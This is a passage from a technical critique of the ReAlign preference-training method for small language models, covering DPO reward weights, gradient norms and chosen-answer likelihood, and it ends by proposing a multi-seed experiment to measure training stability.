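| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Chen and colleagues take the hybrid's high plotted values on strong-model pairs as confirmation that these pairs dominate learning. With the sign corrected, these pairs have the lowest weight in the hybrid by the end of training, because the policy has learned them best. In ReAlign, the revision pairs keep the highest weight.

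Strong-model pairs could still have dominated earlier. For the 1B policy, the hybrid's median strong-model pair gained about 173 in margin, compared with 106 for its median on-policy pair. This agrees with the fast fall in the hybrid's off-policy loss. But a large gain may only mean that the two answers in a pair were easy to tell apart, for example by their length or formatting. It doesn't show that learning these pairs harmed anything else.

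The corrected values also suggest that the policies learned the revision pairs only slightly. Gao and colleagues, who also used $\beta=0.01$, count a pair as learned once the chosen answer's implicit reward stays more than 0.4 above the rejected one's. For the median revision pair, this gap at the end of training was about 0.28 for the 1B policy, 0.09 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.28 for Qwen. By this standard, more than half of each policy's revision pairs were still unlearned. This supports the view that revision was a harder task, which Chen and colleagues also suggest.

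Comparisons between separate runs are less reliable because their settings differ. For the 1B policy, plain on-policy DPO had a higher plotted mean than off-policy DPO (0.670 against 0.626), but the on-policy run used smaller batches and so made about four times as many updates. For Qwen, where both runs used the same batch size and learning rate, the run trained on off-policy pairs had the higher mean (0.630 against 0.558).

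### Weights are not gradients

Even with the correct sign, the weights don't show how large the updates were. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, recorded gradients while training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, also with $\beta=0.01$. The mean gradient norm was 29.9 over the first 83 updates and 90.3 over the rest of the run. Judging by the curvature values they report, the average weight fell from about 0.49 to 0.39. The factor that the weight multiplies in the gradient must therefore have grown almost fourfold.

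Chen and colleagues' abstract describes small models' gradients on off-policy data as unstable, but they report neither gradient norms nor how often training failed. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that learning often diverged suddenly in DPO runs. The ReAlign paper describes no such divergence for the hybrid. Both of the hybrid's losses fell, and its win rate was only about a point below that of off-policy DPO.

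Small gradients wouldn't guarantee small updates either. Adam, the optimiser in the ReAlign experiments, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, plus a small constant called epsilon. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that raising epsilon made collapses rarer. The paper suggests that with a very small epsilon, Adam makes updates of nearly constant size even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. Close revision pairs could cause this problem.

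The chosen answer's likelihood during training is also missing. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) explains why the loss can't stand in for it. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. After one small DPO step on a pair, these log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

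If $\|g_w\|^2=1$, $\|g_l\|^2=4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=1.5$, the changes are −0.5 for the chosen answer and −2.5 for the rejected one. The chosen answer becomes less likely, but the loss still falls because the margin grows by 2. Two revisions by the same reviser may share a lot of text, which tends to increase $g_w\cdot g_l$, so ReAlign could be more prone than the hybrid to making the chosen answer less likely.

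Chen and colleagues may already have had the data to check this, because they trained with Hugging Face's TRL library. According to the *TRL documentation*, the library records the average implicit reward of the chosen answers during DPO. Dividing this reward by $\beta$ gives the average change in the log-probability of those answers.

Without repeat runs, it is also unknown whether ReAlign reduces variation between seeds, as a method that stabilises training should. DPO results in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds, but on different tasks.

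### An experiment that would measure stability

A suitable experiment would start every run from the same SFT checkpoint of one small policy, such as Llama-3.2-3B, and give each prompt an on-policy pair plus one other pair. The experiment would have five versions that differ only in the second pair: another on-policy pair, strong-model answers with or without a draft in the input, or reviser answers with or without a draft in the input. All five would use the same prompts, batch size and number of updates. Comparing the two reviser versions would isolate the effect of the draft.

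Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, provide a template for the gradient measurements. At several checkpoints during DPO on Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, they computed separate gradients for the chosen and rejected answers and tested whether each would move the policy towards the answers it gave at the end of training. On prompts from a different dataset, the gradient for the chosen answers moved the policy in that direction early in training, and the gradient for the rejected answers did so later. A single run with freshly sampled pairs followed a similar pattern. This hints that the source of the data changes the course of training less than the argument for ReAlign assumes, though the result concerns the direction of the updates, not their stability.

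In the proposed experiment, the same method could separate the gradients of on-policy and off-policy pairs, which would directly test the claim that strong-model pairs drown out the on-policy signal. Suppose the on-policy gradient has length 1, the off-policy gradient has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2. A small gradient-descent step using their sum then lowers the on-policy loss only 40% as fast as a step using the on-policy gradient alone, because $1+3\times(-0.2)=0.4$. At a cosine of −0.5, the on-policy loss would rise. The variation in gradient norms between batches and the size of Adam's actual updates would show whether training was erratic.

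The researchers would also track the log-probability per token of the chosen answers on held-out pairs, with and without the draft. They could use Ren's method of recording the policy's most likely next tokens to detect squeezing.

Each version would need to be trained with about five seeds at each of three learning rates, for example $5\times10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. If revision pairs stabilise training, fewer runs should diverge at the highest rate, and scores should vary less between seeds. If the pairs are only harder to learn, their loss would fall slowly, but neither of these improvements would appear.

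Each set of answers should be scored at least twice, to separate the judge's inconsistency from the variation between seeds. *SGDPO* (2025) found that repeated judgments of identical answers varied notably more on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench, another benchmark with a model as judge. If scores still vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two versions' mean scores would have a standard error of 0.63 points with five seeds per version. That would be precise enough to check the 2.5-point gain from anchoring in the ablation, at least on the benchmark's own prompts.

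The experiment would take 75 training runs. Qu and colleagues trained an 8B model on UltraFeedback in less than two hours on four H200 GPUs, so 75 runs with a 3B policy should take a few hundred GPU-hours, not counting the gradient measurements and the judge.
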